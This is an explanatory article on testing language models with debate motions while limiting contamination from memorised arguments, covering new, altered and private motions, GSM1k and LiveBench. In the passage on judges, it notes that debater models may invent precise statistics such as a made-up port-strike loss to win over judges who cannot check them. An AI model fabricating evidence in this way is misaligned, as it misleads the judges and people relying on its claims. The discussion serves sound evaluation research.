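# New, private and altered debate motions for testing language models without rewarding memorised arguments

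## Debate motions, model debates and how memorised material enters them

A debate motion is a contested statement that one side defends and the other attacks. Researchers increasingly use motions to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models argue opposite sides of a motion, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the debate and names a winner. To win, a model has to build a case, find the weak points in its opponent's case and answer objections it could not predict.

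Debate, like other tests of language models, is vulnerable to contamination, which is the presence of test material, or text closely tied to it, in a model's training data. Models learn from enormous collections of public text, which include motions, debate speeches and the usual arguments about public questions. A model with contaminated training data can win by recall, which means producing arguments or evidence it learned for this motion or topic instead of working them out from the case at hand. A judge who sees only the transcript cannot reliably tell the difference.

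Testers have five main safeguards: writing new motions, altering familiar ones, keeping the test set private, restricting its release, and adding canary strings. Canary strings are unique strings that developers can use to filter test files out of training data, and testers can use to check whether a model has learned them. Few researchers have tried these safeguards on debate. Most of the evidence comes from tests in mathematics, coding and question answering, and whether it applies to debate depends on how a model debate works and what material a model could have memorised for it.

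### Motions

Debate motions usually begin with "This house", which means the assembly hearing the debate. Oxford IV's *Motions* (2025), a list that a university tournament posted online, includes "This house regrets the global dominance of American popular culture" and "This house supports Bulgaria nationalizing the Lukoil Neftochim refinery". The verb determines what speakers for the motion must argue, so supporting a nationalisation means defending a policy, while regretting American cultural dominance means arguing that the world would have been better without it. Some motions also have speakers argue from somebody else's position, such as one on the Oxford list in which they argue as the Chinese Communist Party about whether farmers should be free to sell their land.

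The rules around a motion determine how much prepared material a speaker can use. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) describes the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams, two on each side, give eight speeches of about seven minutes. Teams get 15 minutes to prepare, without internet access, and most motions come with a slide that explains key terms. Judges are told to think like ordinary intelligent voters and to discount specialised concepts that a speaker fails to explain. Bringing a finished case would defeat the purpose of this format. In American policy debate, by contrast, students argue one broad resolution for a whole year, and the evidence a team brings often decides the round, as *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) explains. A team that arrived without a prepared case would probably lose.

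Model debates tend to resemble parliamentary debates, in that the model receives a motion and starts arguing. But what the model retained from training gives it far more preparation than the 15 minutes allowed in parliamentary debate.

### One debate from motion to verdict

The LLM Debate Benchmark is a public project that ranks language models by having them debate. Its June 2026 snapshot contains 683 topics. In each debate, one model defends a topic and another attacks it, over ten turns in total. A panel of three model judges reads the transcript and names a winner. The two models also debate the topic with sides swapped, and the two debates form a side-swapped matchup. The project publishes its transcripts, so outsiders can check the verdicts against the speeches, but later models may also train on the published arguments.

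Tests differ in what they give a model before it speaks. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, ran eight-turn debates and gave each speaker the motion, its side and role, the previous speech and the debate so far. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used three rounds and had both models write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither could respond to the other. Such an opening speech depends only on the motion, the instructions and what the model learned in training, so a memorised case is easier to use there than in a rebuttal, which has to fit what the opponent argued.

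Testers have models swap sides because motions are often lopsided. Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six motions, and the opposition won 71.7% of the debates. If two equally good models debated ten motions like these and one always opposed, that model would win about seven and look much stronger. Having each model oppose once on every motion cancels out this advantage. Only 38.3% of the verdicts in the same experiment were unanimous, which is a reason to use several judges.

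The wins and losses then go into a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning head-to-head results into ratings. It gives each debater a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a debater of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three debates out of four. Finding the strengths that best fit all the results together allows a ranking to include debaters that never faced each other.

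Neither the swap nor the rating removes an advantage from memory. If one model has learned good cases for both sides of a motion and its opponent has learned none, it will tend to do better in both debates, and this will raise its Bradley–Terry rating as if it were the stronger debater. If both models have learned the same material, the advantage may largely cancel. The debate then compares how well they select and present what they remember, which is a skill, but probably not the one the tester meant to measure.

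### Where studies get their motions

Many researchers borrow motions from human tournaments, whose organisers try to choose questions with arguments on each side. Prasad and Nguyen adapted their six motions from the World Schools Debating Championships and added explicit burdens of proof, which state what each side must establish to win. Lai took 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship archive for 2023 to 2026 and gave them to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Tiwari and colleagues collected 32 whole tournament debates with their motions. The models in their test read the human speeches and try to predict the judges' scores and rankings, rather than debating themselves.

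Newspapers and debate websites are another source of motions. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), a study of planning methods for debating models, drew 52 motions from the website Open to Debate, the opinion section of the New York Times and earlier research datasets. Two expert debaters rated how polarised each motion was, and the researchers kept the 13 less polarised ones, including the claim that AI will lead to the decline of human creative arts. This filter may well make the debates fairer, but it doesn't screen out familiar subjects, and people have usually written a good deal about a subject before it reaches the opinion pages.

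Researchers can also download motions in bulk. *Debate Championship for LLMs* sampled 1,000 motions from a public dataset of more than 10,000, which anyone gathering training data can also download. In this small tournament, models wrote single arguments of 150 to 250 words for a model judge. *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) drew six random topics for its exploratory debates from ClaimRev, a research corpus of claims from online debate.

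*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) put the model Llama 3.1 405B through 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters for each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about equal marks for most matters of substance, including evidence and originality. This is good evidence that the model argues about as well as experienced debaters, but much weaker evidence about where its arguments came from. Raters can judge originality only against what they have heard before, so an argument copied from an obscure transcript would sound original to most people.

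A motion is familiar to a model if it was public, in the same or close wording, before the model's training data was collected. Vienna IV's *Motions* (2026), another tournament's list, includes "This house would abolish perpetual private ownership of land". A model whose training data stops in 2025 cannot have learned that list, but it has almost certainly learned a lot about land ownership, which the economist Henry George made a famous issue in 1879.

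### Four things a model may have learned

So "has the model seen this motion?" is too coarse a question. Take the motion on the Bulgarian refinery. There are at least four things a model might have learned that bear on it, and they matter to very different degrees:

- the wording of the motion, for instance from the tournament's own page
- a full case on the motion, or a transcript of a debate about it
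- the stock arguments on its topic, meaning those that people commonly make in public text
- general knowledge, such as what a refinery does, that Lukoil is a Russian company and that Bulgaria belongs to the European Union.

Memorising a motion's wording doesn't by itself help a model win, because the wording contains no argument. For testers, it is mainly a warning that the model may also have learned speeches about the motion. Such speeches are easy to find. Tiwari and colleagues built *DebateBench* from YouTube recordings, which they transcribed with speech-recognition software and then corrected. A model trained on such a transcript would have seen what testers most clearly want to exclude: which arguments each side used, how the other side replied and where the replies fell short.

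A debate test has to let models use general knowledge. A model that did not know what a refinery was could do little more than rearrange the words of a motion about one. Much of the reasoning in a debate consists of working out what familiar facts imply for a new question, and the judge needs some of the same facts to tell a plausible claim from a silly one. Even the parliamentary format, which bans the internet during preparation, lets speakers use whatever they already know.

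Stock arguments are the difficult case. For the refinery, they might include the claims that state-run firms waste money, that seizing property frightens investors, and that no government should leave its fuel supply under foreign control. These would work equally well in a debate about a Hungarian power station. A tester cannot eliminate such arguments, and good human debaters use them constantly, but the tester can reasonably want a score that does not rest on them alone. A model may have merely recalled the claim that expropriation frightens investors, but it has to do at least some reasoning about the case to argue whether investors would view the seizure of a Russian company's refinery differently from the seizure of a German one.

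There is some evidence that models rely heavily on common arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by human writers with essays by models from several providers, across 195 New York Times debates. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, meaning that nobody else writing on the question made them, compared with 3.4% for models under ordinary prompting. In a second collection of longer essays, from 61 forums, the figures were 78.6% for human writers and 18.4% for models. In the New York Times set, 77% of the models' main arguments substantially overlapped with one that a human writer had made in the same debate.

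These numbers are consistent with models drawing on a shared stock of arguments, but they do not prove recall. Several models could reach the same argument independently because it is the obvious one, and a newspaper that hosts a debate has reason to pick contributors who differ, which would raise the human figure. The essays were also written without an opponent to answer. Still, if models tend to make the same arguments, each one's case is fairly predictable and stock rebuttals will often fit it, so rebuttals in a debate test would give weaker protection against recall.

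Recall of this kind is also hard to spot in the text. Lai points out that a later speech can repeat an earlier claim or mechanism in different words. To detect this, Lai used software that represents the meaning of each argument as a list of numbers and compared every argument with the closest earlier one in the same debate. The similarity scores matched human annotators' labels only weakly on individual pairs, although the pairs scored as most similar contained more real repetition. Lai studied repetition within a debate, not memory of training data, but memorised arguments should be hard to detect for the same reason, because a search for copied sentences will miss a stock argument that has been reworded.

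Some debate systems use stored arguments on purpose. *R-Debater* (2025) describes one that retrieves material from earlier debates, and the Touché task that Miyaguchi and colleagues entered gives models a collection of arguments to use. In both cases, using existing arguments well is part of the skill. The tester can also look up which arguments the system had available, which is usually impossible for arguments a model learned in training.

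### Debate has no answer key

A model that has memorised the questions and answers in a mathematics or multiple-choice test gets full marks without reasoning, and researchers have measured this kind of leakage in several well-known tests. A debate has no single correct answer to memorise. The same motion can produce very different debates, and a memorised speech may fail to answer the opponent's best point, which a careful judge should notice.

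This makes exact memorisation less useful in debate than in an exam, but partial memorisation more useful. Remembering half the answer to a calculation is often useless, but a debater can win with half of a remembered case, such as one good example and the standard reply to the strongest objection.

Language models have plenty of debate material to memorise. Roush and colleagues assembled *OpenDebateEvidence* from files that American school and college teams had shared online. It holds more than 3.5 million documents from 1,366 schools, covering 68 topics from 2014 to 2022. Each document is a "card" containing a source text with its citation, marks showing which parts to read aloud, and a "tag", a deliberately one-sided summary of what the passage is supposed to prove. Other labels record the type of argument, such as "Oil Disadvantage", and the speech in which to use it. A model trained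 on these files therefore gets evidence already sorted by the claim it supports and when to use it.

To test what models gain from such training, Roush and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on a million examples and had it summarise cards. Its score for word overlap with the debaters' own tags rose from 25.4% to 32.2%, and a model judge's rating of how well the summaries supported the argument rose from 7.0 to 7.8 out of 10. The test measured summarising, not debating, and it does not establish that any commercial model has trained on the collection. But they published the collection partly as training material, and anyone can download it. LAION, an organisation that releases open datasets for machine learning, has also announced a collection of whole debates from the Cambridge Union and the Oxford Union, two student debating societies, with some limits on access.

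Dropping a leaked motion helps less than dropping a leaked exam question, because the next motion on the same topic may require many of the same evidence cards.

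## Writing new motions

A new motion is one that a tester writes for the test and that nobody published before the developer collected the model's training data. Organisers of British Parliamentary debates guard against prepared speeches in a similar way, by keeping each motion secret until the 15 minutes of preparation begin. The secrecy protects only one round of debates, because the speeches often become public afterwards, as did the 256 that Tiwari and colleagues collected.

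A new motion protects well against memorised speeches but less well against memorised stock arguments. Its protection against stock arguments depends on the kind of motion and how carefully the tester writes it.

### From a dispute to a finished motion

Writing a new motion takes seven steps: choosing a dispute, drafting the motion, searching public text for close matches, testing that either side can win, matching the difficulty to that of familiar motions, recording the date, and retiring the motion once it is public.

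In a good dispute, people who accept the same facts would still disagree. One example is whether residents or passing drivers should control a city street. A tester might draft the motion "This house would give every adult the right to close one street to cars for one day a year". The tester still needs to settle details such as whether ambulances may pass and whether people can close a street they don't live on. Otherwise, the models may spend the debate arguing about what the motion means. Prasad and Nguyen wrote such details into their motions. One would make US state governors face a recall election if 20% of registered voters sign a petition within 90 days, and it lists impeachment by the state legislature as the alternative.

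The search for close matches has to cover more than exact wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where a test item appears word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with small changes such as synonyms or an added opening sentence. They warn that exact matching often misses contaminated items. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that scores models on newly published text, also covers text that overlaps only in meaning.

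For the street motion, the tester would search for the exact sentence, then for rewordings such as "should residents be able to pedestrianise a street for a day?", and then for the idea itself. The last search would find many pages about car-free Sundays and streets closed for children's play. The tester could still use the motion, but would know which arguments a model has probably learned. Finding nothing would not prove that the motion is new, because training data can include text that search engines do not index.

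To check that both sides can win, the tester can have a model debate a copy of itself. The copies are equally skilled, so a large lead for one side must come from the motion, the format or the judge. Prasad and Nguyen tried to balance their motions, but the opposition still won often and they could not explain why. It is therefore worth running the same test on some familiar motions. If the opposition wins 70% of the debates on both the new motion and the familiar ones, rewriting the new motion will probably not fix the problem.

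A few trial debates will reveal only severe imbalance, but that is the most harmful kind. If one side wins nine debates in ten, two equal models that debate the motion twice, swapping sides, will win once each 82% of the time, compared with 50% for an even motion. Two models will also tend to win once each when one is somewhat better, so the tester learns little about which is better.

### Matching difficulty, and what happened to GSM1k

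The most careful precedent for matching difficulty comes from arithmetic. OpenAI released GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school-level problems, in 2021, and researchers later suspected that models had memorised parts of it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a commissioned set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, all written by people without help from language models.

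Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because large numbers are harder for models.

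Zhang and colleagues then compared the two sets in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked for the odd one out. People found it 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for the old set and 4.36 for the new one, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
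- They ran two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed. These scored about the same on both sets.

After all this, a model that did clearly worse on GSM1k had probably gained something from exposure to GSM8k. Accuracy fell by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed a consistent gap, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was one cause. But Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so the same score can reflect both some recall and a fair amount of reasoning.

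GSM1k did not stay useful for long. Scale AI, which commissioned the problems, marked the leaderboard on its *Math* page "deprecated" in January 2025, and the top five models there all scored above 95%. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, now hosts a test set. Developers can download it, so later models may have trained on it.

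Testers can adapt all three comparisons to debate. Experienced debaters can try to pick out the new motion from a set that also contains four familiar ones. They can also prepare each motion for 15 minutes and count the good arguments they find for each side. A model trained before any of the motions became public can serve as the control.

Harder arithmetic problems lower every model's accuracy, but harder motions leave the average win rate at 50%, because one side wins every debate. They may instead change how reliably the better debater wins. If both models struggle to find anything to say, the verdict will depend more on the judge's quirks, so testers should also compare how often judges agree. Prasad and Nguyen's judges split on 80% of debates about shareholdings in social media companies and 50% of those about space policy, but with only about ten debates on each motion, the difference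 could be chance.

### Recording dates and retiring motions

A useful record includes the day the tester finished the motion, the most recent fact it depends on, the day anyone first sent it to a model, and the day it became public. Later testers can then work out which models it is still new to. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, similarly attaches a contest date to every problem. Testers can then keep only the problems that came out after a model's training cutoff or release, according to systems-analysis.ru.

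Such dates can make a large difference. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that models' scores on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, drop sharply on problems published after the training cutoff. On problems published before it, scores rise with how often the problem appears on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tournament motions would probably show a similar effect, although it may be smaller.

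LiveBench is the best-known benchmark that retires its questions on a schedule. Its questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following, and many come from recent competitions, papers, news articles and datasets. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions in each update, which would renew the whole test roughly every six months. They hold back new questions for a month and replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. A debate test could follow the same schedule, retiring its oldest motions and those that the same side nearly always wins.

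Refreshing a debate test would take more work than refreshing LiveBench, which is limited to about 50 models and 200 new questions a month. If each of 50 models debated every other model on both sides, a single new motion would require 2,450 debates. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a ranking from far fewer, but the tester would still have to reuse some models each time to make old and new ratings comparable.

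Inspect Evals, a UK government library of model tests, was still being updated in February 2026. Its *LiveBench* page describes a full refresh every six months, with the newest questions held back. Users can choose an edition by date, but the results the library displays come from the June and August 2024 editions, whose questions are now old and public. A refreshed test protects against memorised answers only when people run the current edition, and debate testers who reuse last year's motions because the software already works will have the same problem. The page also calls LiveBench "contamination-free", whereas the published paper uses "contamination-limited", which is the safer description.

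### Events, untried policies and invented cases

The easiest new motion to write is about an event after the training cutoff. Suppose that a strike by crane operators closes the port of Rotterdam after the cutoff of every model in the test. The motion could be "This house would ban strikes by crane operators at the port of Rotterdam". The models can't have memorised a speech about this strike, but they have learned the stock arguments that workers need strikes as a bargaining tool, that strikes hurt people outside the dispute, and that essential services deserve special rules. A model could therefore reuse most of a memorised speech about a nurses' strike and change only the details.

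*LatestEval* (2023), which automatically builds tests from the newest available texts, found that popular models had memorised a negligible amount of its material. This is good evidence that models haven't memorised recent texts, but little evidence about whether they have memorised the arguments they might use to discuss those texts.

A motion can also propose a policy that nobody has suggested before, as the street motion tries to do. The stock arguments concern pollution, neighbourhood life, deliveries to shops and access for disabled people, but the motion also creates a problem that a model has to work out for itself. In a city with 500,000 adults and 5,000 streets, if every adult used this right, the average street would be closed for 100 days a year, and a few unpopular main roads might hardly ever open. A model that raises this problem has probably done some reasoning about the case.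 However, strange policies often favour the opposition, which can win by calling them impractical. Nobody can be certain, either, that a policy has never been proposed before.

The third kind is set in an invented case, and both debaters and the judge receive an information sheet with all the facts. For example:

- Ostrel is an island of 6,000 people with one spring, which yields 900,000 litres of water a day.
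- Households use 600,000 litres, and a bottling plant that employs 400 people uses 250,000.
- Within five years, the spring's yield will fall to 750,000 litres.
- The plant's licence has ten years left. Ending it early would cost the council a year's budget in compensation.

The motion is "This house, as the council of Ostrel, would end the bottling plant's licence now". Stock arguments still apply: water is a basic need, jobs matter to small communities, and governments should keep their contracts. But the sheet gives the models facts to apply them to. Households and the plant together will soon need 100,000 litres more than the spring can supply, so the proposition can argue from a shortage. The opposition can answer that cutting the plant's share to 150,000 litres would solve the shortage without closing the plant. The proposition then has to explain why the council could not negotiate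 that cut, or why that would be too risky.

An invented case gives the strongest protection against memorised evidence, because no real statistics about Ostrel exist. The tester can also adjust the balance by changing a number, such as by halving the compensation if the opposition wins too often. But such a motion takes longer to write and tests a narrower skill. Debaters usually have to decide which facts about the world are relevant, and here the tester has already done most of that. Event motions still require debaters to make that choice, but they go stale fastest. A motion about an untried policy falls between the two and can stay in use until it leaks.

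### Old arguments under new wording

The main weakness of new motions is that old arguments can still apply despite the new wording. One of Prasad and Nguyen's motions would require the G20 countries to join a single carbon trading market with quarterly auctions, instead of letting each country run its own carbon tax. That exact proposal may be new, but economists have compared carbon trading with carbon taxes for decades, and a model can recite the comparison without mentioning the G20 or the auctions.

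A simple check is to write a short speech for each side that ignores every detail peculiar to the motion. If those speeches would satisfy a judge, the motion is new mostly in name. The tester can then add facts that make a stock argument incomplete or wrong, as the water figures do for Ostrel. (Making such changes to a familiar motion is a safeguard in its own right.)

This weakness also limits what debate testers can take from GSM1k. A model that learns from old problems how to divide a bill and then divides a new one correctly has the skill the test is meant to measure, but a model that has learned from old debates that strikes hurt bystanders may show very little by repeating this about Rotterdam. A lower score on new motions than on familiar ones would suggest that the model had relied on speeches or evidence tied to the familiar ones. If the score didn't drop, testers couldn't tell whether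 the model had reasoned well on both sets or used the same stock arguments.

### Motions drafted by a language model

Writing motions by hand is slow, but language models can produce hundreds in minutes. *Auto-Arena* (2024) has models generate new questions, which other models then debate. By an exact-match measure, 2% of its questions were contaminated, much less than in fixed public tests. *Auto-Arena* also credits the debates with reducing contamination, because models have to plan, find flaws in their opponent's answers and come up with further questions.

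The 2% figure eases concerns about copied wording, but little else. A model drafts motions from what it has learned, so it will tend to choose disputes that people have already written about, and those come with stock arguments. The debating models were trained on much of the same text. If one of them comes from the same developer as the drafting model, the motions may also suit it unusually well.

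It seems safer to have people choose the disputes and use a model for tasks such as suggesting rewordings to search for or listing the stock arguments a draft is likely to prompt. If a model does draft the motions, it should not be one of the competitors, and its motions should go through the same searches and trials as any others. The model's provider will also have received the text, unless the model runs on the tester's own computers.

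### Uncertain cutoffs and web search

Event motions depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, and a published cutoff is only a rough guide. Developers may train a model further on material from after the cutoff, and they sometimes update a model without changing its name. It is safer to use only events that took place after the model's release, since a fixed version cannot have learned about them, although this delays testing of the newest models.

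Testers can also look for signs of the cutoff in a model's behaviour. *Uncheatable Eval* describes an earlier project, FreshBench, which measured the probabilities that models assign to texts from different dates. If a model predicts text noticeably worse from a certain month onwards, its training data may contain less text from around then on. This method requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

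In a comparison of several models, a model whose training data ends after the Rotterdam strike has an advantage, unrelated to debating skill, over one whose data ends before it. Choosing an event later than every model's cutoff avoids the problem. Giving both models the same information sheet also helps, although the newer model may still know the surrounding politics better.

The cutoff matters little if a model can search the web during a debate, because it can read the morning's commentary on the strike and repeat the best argument it finds. Testers can turn search off and check the model's record of tool use afterwards, but with a commercial service they have to trust that the provider's switch works. Running a model on a computer without a network connection removes that doubt. The Ostrel motion is less vulnerable to search because the web has nothing about the island, but a model can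 still look up what people usually say about bottling plants.

A tester might reasonably allow search, since people use models with search. Both debaters should then have the same tools, and the result measures skill at research as well as argument.

### What newness costs the judge

A judge model usually has a training cutoff too. If that cutoff falls before the Rotterdam strike, the judge's training data can't show how long the strike lasted, what it cost or whether it happened. A debater can make up a figure, such as a €340 million loss to Dutch exporters, and the judge can't detect that it is false. On a familiar motion, the judge would detect at least some made-up figures using its general knowledge.

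Common judging instructions may worsen the problem of invented evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen told debaters that specific statistics and named cases with dates or numbers counted as the strongest evidence, and that general examples were weak. They told judges to prefer specific, verifiable evidence, but to decide only on the text of the debate, without outside knowledge. Although each instruction is sensible by itself, a judge who follows both can only reward evidence for looking verifiable, so a model that invents a precise number may beat one that admits it has none.

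The simplest remedy is to give the judge an information sheet and tell it to disregard any specific claim about the event that is not on the sheet. This works well for invented cases, where the sheet contains all the facts. For real events, a rule strict enough to exclude invented statistics will also exclude true ones that the tester left out. Debaters can also get around the rule by inventing a parallel from elsewhere, such as a port strike in Chile that supposedly ended badly.

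A judge with a later training cutoff, or with web search, can catch more false claims. But failing to find an obscure survey in a search doesn't prove that the survey was made up. A judge that searches may also find a columnist's opinion on the motion and adopt it. Alternatively, people can check the facts after the debate and mark false claims before the judge reads the transcript. This is probably the most reliable method, but it is the slowest, because a ten-turn debate can easily contain dozens of factual claims.

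### Competitions as a model for testing

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that competitions with new tasks are the soundest way to test generative models. Traditional machine-learning tests draw the training and test examples from the same source, so a good score shows that a model can handle similar examples. But people want to know how generative models handle tasks unlike any they have met. A task no longer counts as new once a developer might have seen it, so Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They conclude that the way to compare many models fairly is to give them all the new task at the same time.

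Sculley and colleagues describe several competitions of this kind. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize, a coding contest, froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems people had reported during that time. Organisers can also run models on isolated machines with no network access, which guards against both web search and leaks. LiveBench falls short of this standard because some of its source material is already public when the models see it. They add that frequent changes to a test can change what counts as success.

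The paper came from Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such competitions and so has an interest in promoting them. It gives examples of leaks but does not directly compare competitions with other tests. It also reports that image-recognition models ranked almost the same on new pictures as on old ones that had been heavily reused for years, which is some evidence against its case. But those models had not learned from a large part of the public internet, and the basic argument about timing seems right.

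It also suits debate, where tournaments already release a motion to everyone at once. A tester could do the same with models and finish every matchup before publishing anything. Judging would remain a problem, since Sculley and colleagues define a competition as having an objective scoring function, and debate has none.

Their rule about leaks also conflicts with the trials that show whether both sides can win, because sending a motion to a commercial model counts as a leak under that rule. Testers can instead run the trials with human debaters or with open models on their own machines, but a motion that is balanced for those debaters may be lopsided for the stronger models in the competition.

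## Altering familiar motions

An altered motion is a familiar motion with its context, actors or quantities deliberately changed so that some of the stock arguments no longer work. The tester can then see whether a model uses those arguments anyway. Familiar motions suit this test because anyone can look up their stock arguments, and a capable model has almost certainly learned them. With a new motion, the tester can only guess what the model will try to recall.

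Altered motions can show recall more directly than completely new ones, but their results are harder to interpret because the change may also make the debate more difficult or more one-sided.

### Edits and paraphrases

A context edit changes the circumstances in which the motion would apply, such as the country or the resources people have. An actor edit changes who takes the action or whom it affects. A quantity edit changes an amount, such as a price, an age limit or a length of time. A paraphrase changes only the wording, so the old arguments should work as well as before.

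The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a reworded motion is an edit or a paraphrase. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair in which Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the reader must work out which of them always gets the easier cases. The answer is Maria, but changing "easier" to "harder" makes it Sarah. A tester can also replace nearly every word of a motion without changing the dispute.

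Paraphrasing a motion offers little protection against recall. Chen and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a reworded test item counts as contaminated, because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers it is remembering or reasoning. The case for counting reworded debate motions as contaminated seems strong, since a model that recognises the topic can use everything it has memorised about that topic.

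*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a paper about AI agents that misapply what they have learned from earlier tasks, applies both kinds of change to school mathematics. An agent may have learned, for example, that the words "in total" call for addition. Some test questions keep such a phrase but require a different operation, much as an altered motion keeps the familiar topic but requires different arguments. Other questions remove the phrase and keep the operation, as a paraphrase does. An agent that relies on the phrase will tend to do badly on both kinds of question.

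### The smartphone motion

In the familiar motion "Schools should ban smartphones during the school day by default", the words "by default" mean that the ban applies unless a school makes an exception. One paraphrase is "Unless there is a special reason, schools should not allow smartphones during the school day".

Before running any debates, the tester lists the stock arguments on each side of the original motion and notes whether each one survives, fails or reverses in each altered version. An argument fails if the edit makes it false or irrelevant, and reverses if it now helps the other side.

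The context edit keeps the motion's wording but adds an information sheet stating that the pupils share no common language and that their phones are their only translation tool. Speakers for a ban often argue that pupils without phones talk to each other more at break. These pupils would talk less, so the argument now counts against the ban. Speakers also argue that schools can make exceptions for the few pupils who need a phone, such as a diabetic pupil who monitors blood sugar with one. This argument fails because every pupil now needs a phone. A careful speaker might propose allowing phones only for translation, which would be a new and fairly good argument. The claim that phones distract pupils from lessons still applies, but the speaker now has to explain why distraction is worse than not understanding the teacher.

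The actor edit produces "Universities should ban smartphones during the teaching day by default". University students are mostly adults, so it matters much less that parents can reach them, and opponents of the ban can no longer argue that young people must learn to control their phone use before adulthood. Supporters can no longer argue that staff can collect phones once, at the gate, because university students come and go all day.

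The quantity edit produces "Schools should ban smartphones during the first ten minutes of each lesson by default". In a school with six lessons a day, the ban lasts one hour. Pupils have their phones at break, so the argument about break-time conversation fails. Parents would rarely have to wait more than ten minutes to reach a child, which removes most of the force of the argument about emergencies. Enforcement gets harder, however, because teachers would have to collect or check phones six times a day, whereas under the original ban they could do it once. If a model's answer includes the claim that a shorter ban must be easier to enforce, the model has probably not worked through how the ban would operate.

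| Stock argument | Phones are the only translation tool | Universities | First ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: phones distract pupils from lessons | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| For: pupils without phones talk more at break | Reverses | Survives | Fails |
| For: exceptions can cover the few pupils who need a phone | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| For: staff can collect phones once, at the gate | Survives | Fails | Fails |
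| Against: parents need to be able to reach their children | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Against: pupils must learn to control their phone use before adulthood | Survives | Fails | Disputed |

Writing the list in advance stops the tester from deciding which arguments count as outdated after seeing who used them. At least two people should label the arguments independently, and the tester should leave out any they disagree on. For example, they might disagree on the last entry in the table because one thinks a ten-minute ban leaves pupils plenty of time to practise self-control, while the other thinks any ban teaches them to rely on rules.

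An edit can also turn one familiar motion into another. People have argued for years about laptops and phones in lectures, so a model may have learned a case that fits the university version quite well. The translation version is further from public debate. Testers should therefore search for close matches to an altered motion, as they would for a new one.

### The carry-over rate

The carry-over rate is the share of speeches that use an argument the edit made false or irrelevant:

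carry-over rate = speeches that use at least one such argument ÷ all speeches on the altered motion

A reversed argument counts if the speaker uses it for its old side. A speech doesn't count if it mentions a failed argument only to reject it, or if it explains why the argument still applies despite the edit. If an edit undermines arguments on only one side, as the translation edit does in the table, the tester should calculate the rate from that side's speeches alone. Including the other side's speeches would halve the rate, even though the edit undermined none of their arguments.

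The following figures are invented. Two models, A and B, each give 50 speeches on the university motion, half of them on each side.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches on the university motion | 50 | 50 |
| Speeches that use a failed argument | 20 | 5 |
| Carry-over rate | 40% | 10% |
| Debates won against the same opponents | 50% | 50% |

A's carry-over rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and B's is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. With 50 speeches, the margin of error on A's rate is about 14 percentage points either way, and somewhat larger if speeches from the same debate resemble each other.

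A tester who looked only at wins would think the two models were equally good. A could rely on outdated arguments and still win half its debates if it were more fluent than its opponents, or if it made one excellent point in each speech that outweighed the bad one. Its opponents might also be reciting the school debate. If A says that parents need to reach their children, an opponent may give the standard reply that parents can telephone the school office. The reply makes as little sense at a university as A's argument does, but it sounds like a rebuttal, and a judge model that has learned the same exchange may well accept it.

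The carry-over rate's greatest advantage is probably that it can reveal recall shared by every model. If all the models recited the old debate, their carry-over rates would all be high, but their win rates would still average 50%.

*MatheMagic* (2025) applies a similar measure to arithmetic. It changes the rules of arithmetic, shows a model examples of the new rules, and measures both accuracy and how often the model gives the answer that would be correct under the ordinary rules. Qwen2.5 32B adapted only partly as it saw more examples, and less capable models mostly kept returning to ordinary arithmetic even after many. An answer that exactly fits the old rules suggests that the model fell back on what it had memorised, whereas other wrong answers could have many causes.

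*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes the same tendency. To create each test problem, a language model replaced one rule of a standard problem with an invented one and wrote a new solution. The fine-tuned models tended to ignore the invented rule, even though the problem stated it, and to reason from the rule they had learned.

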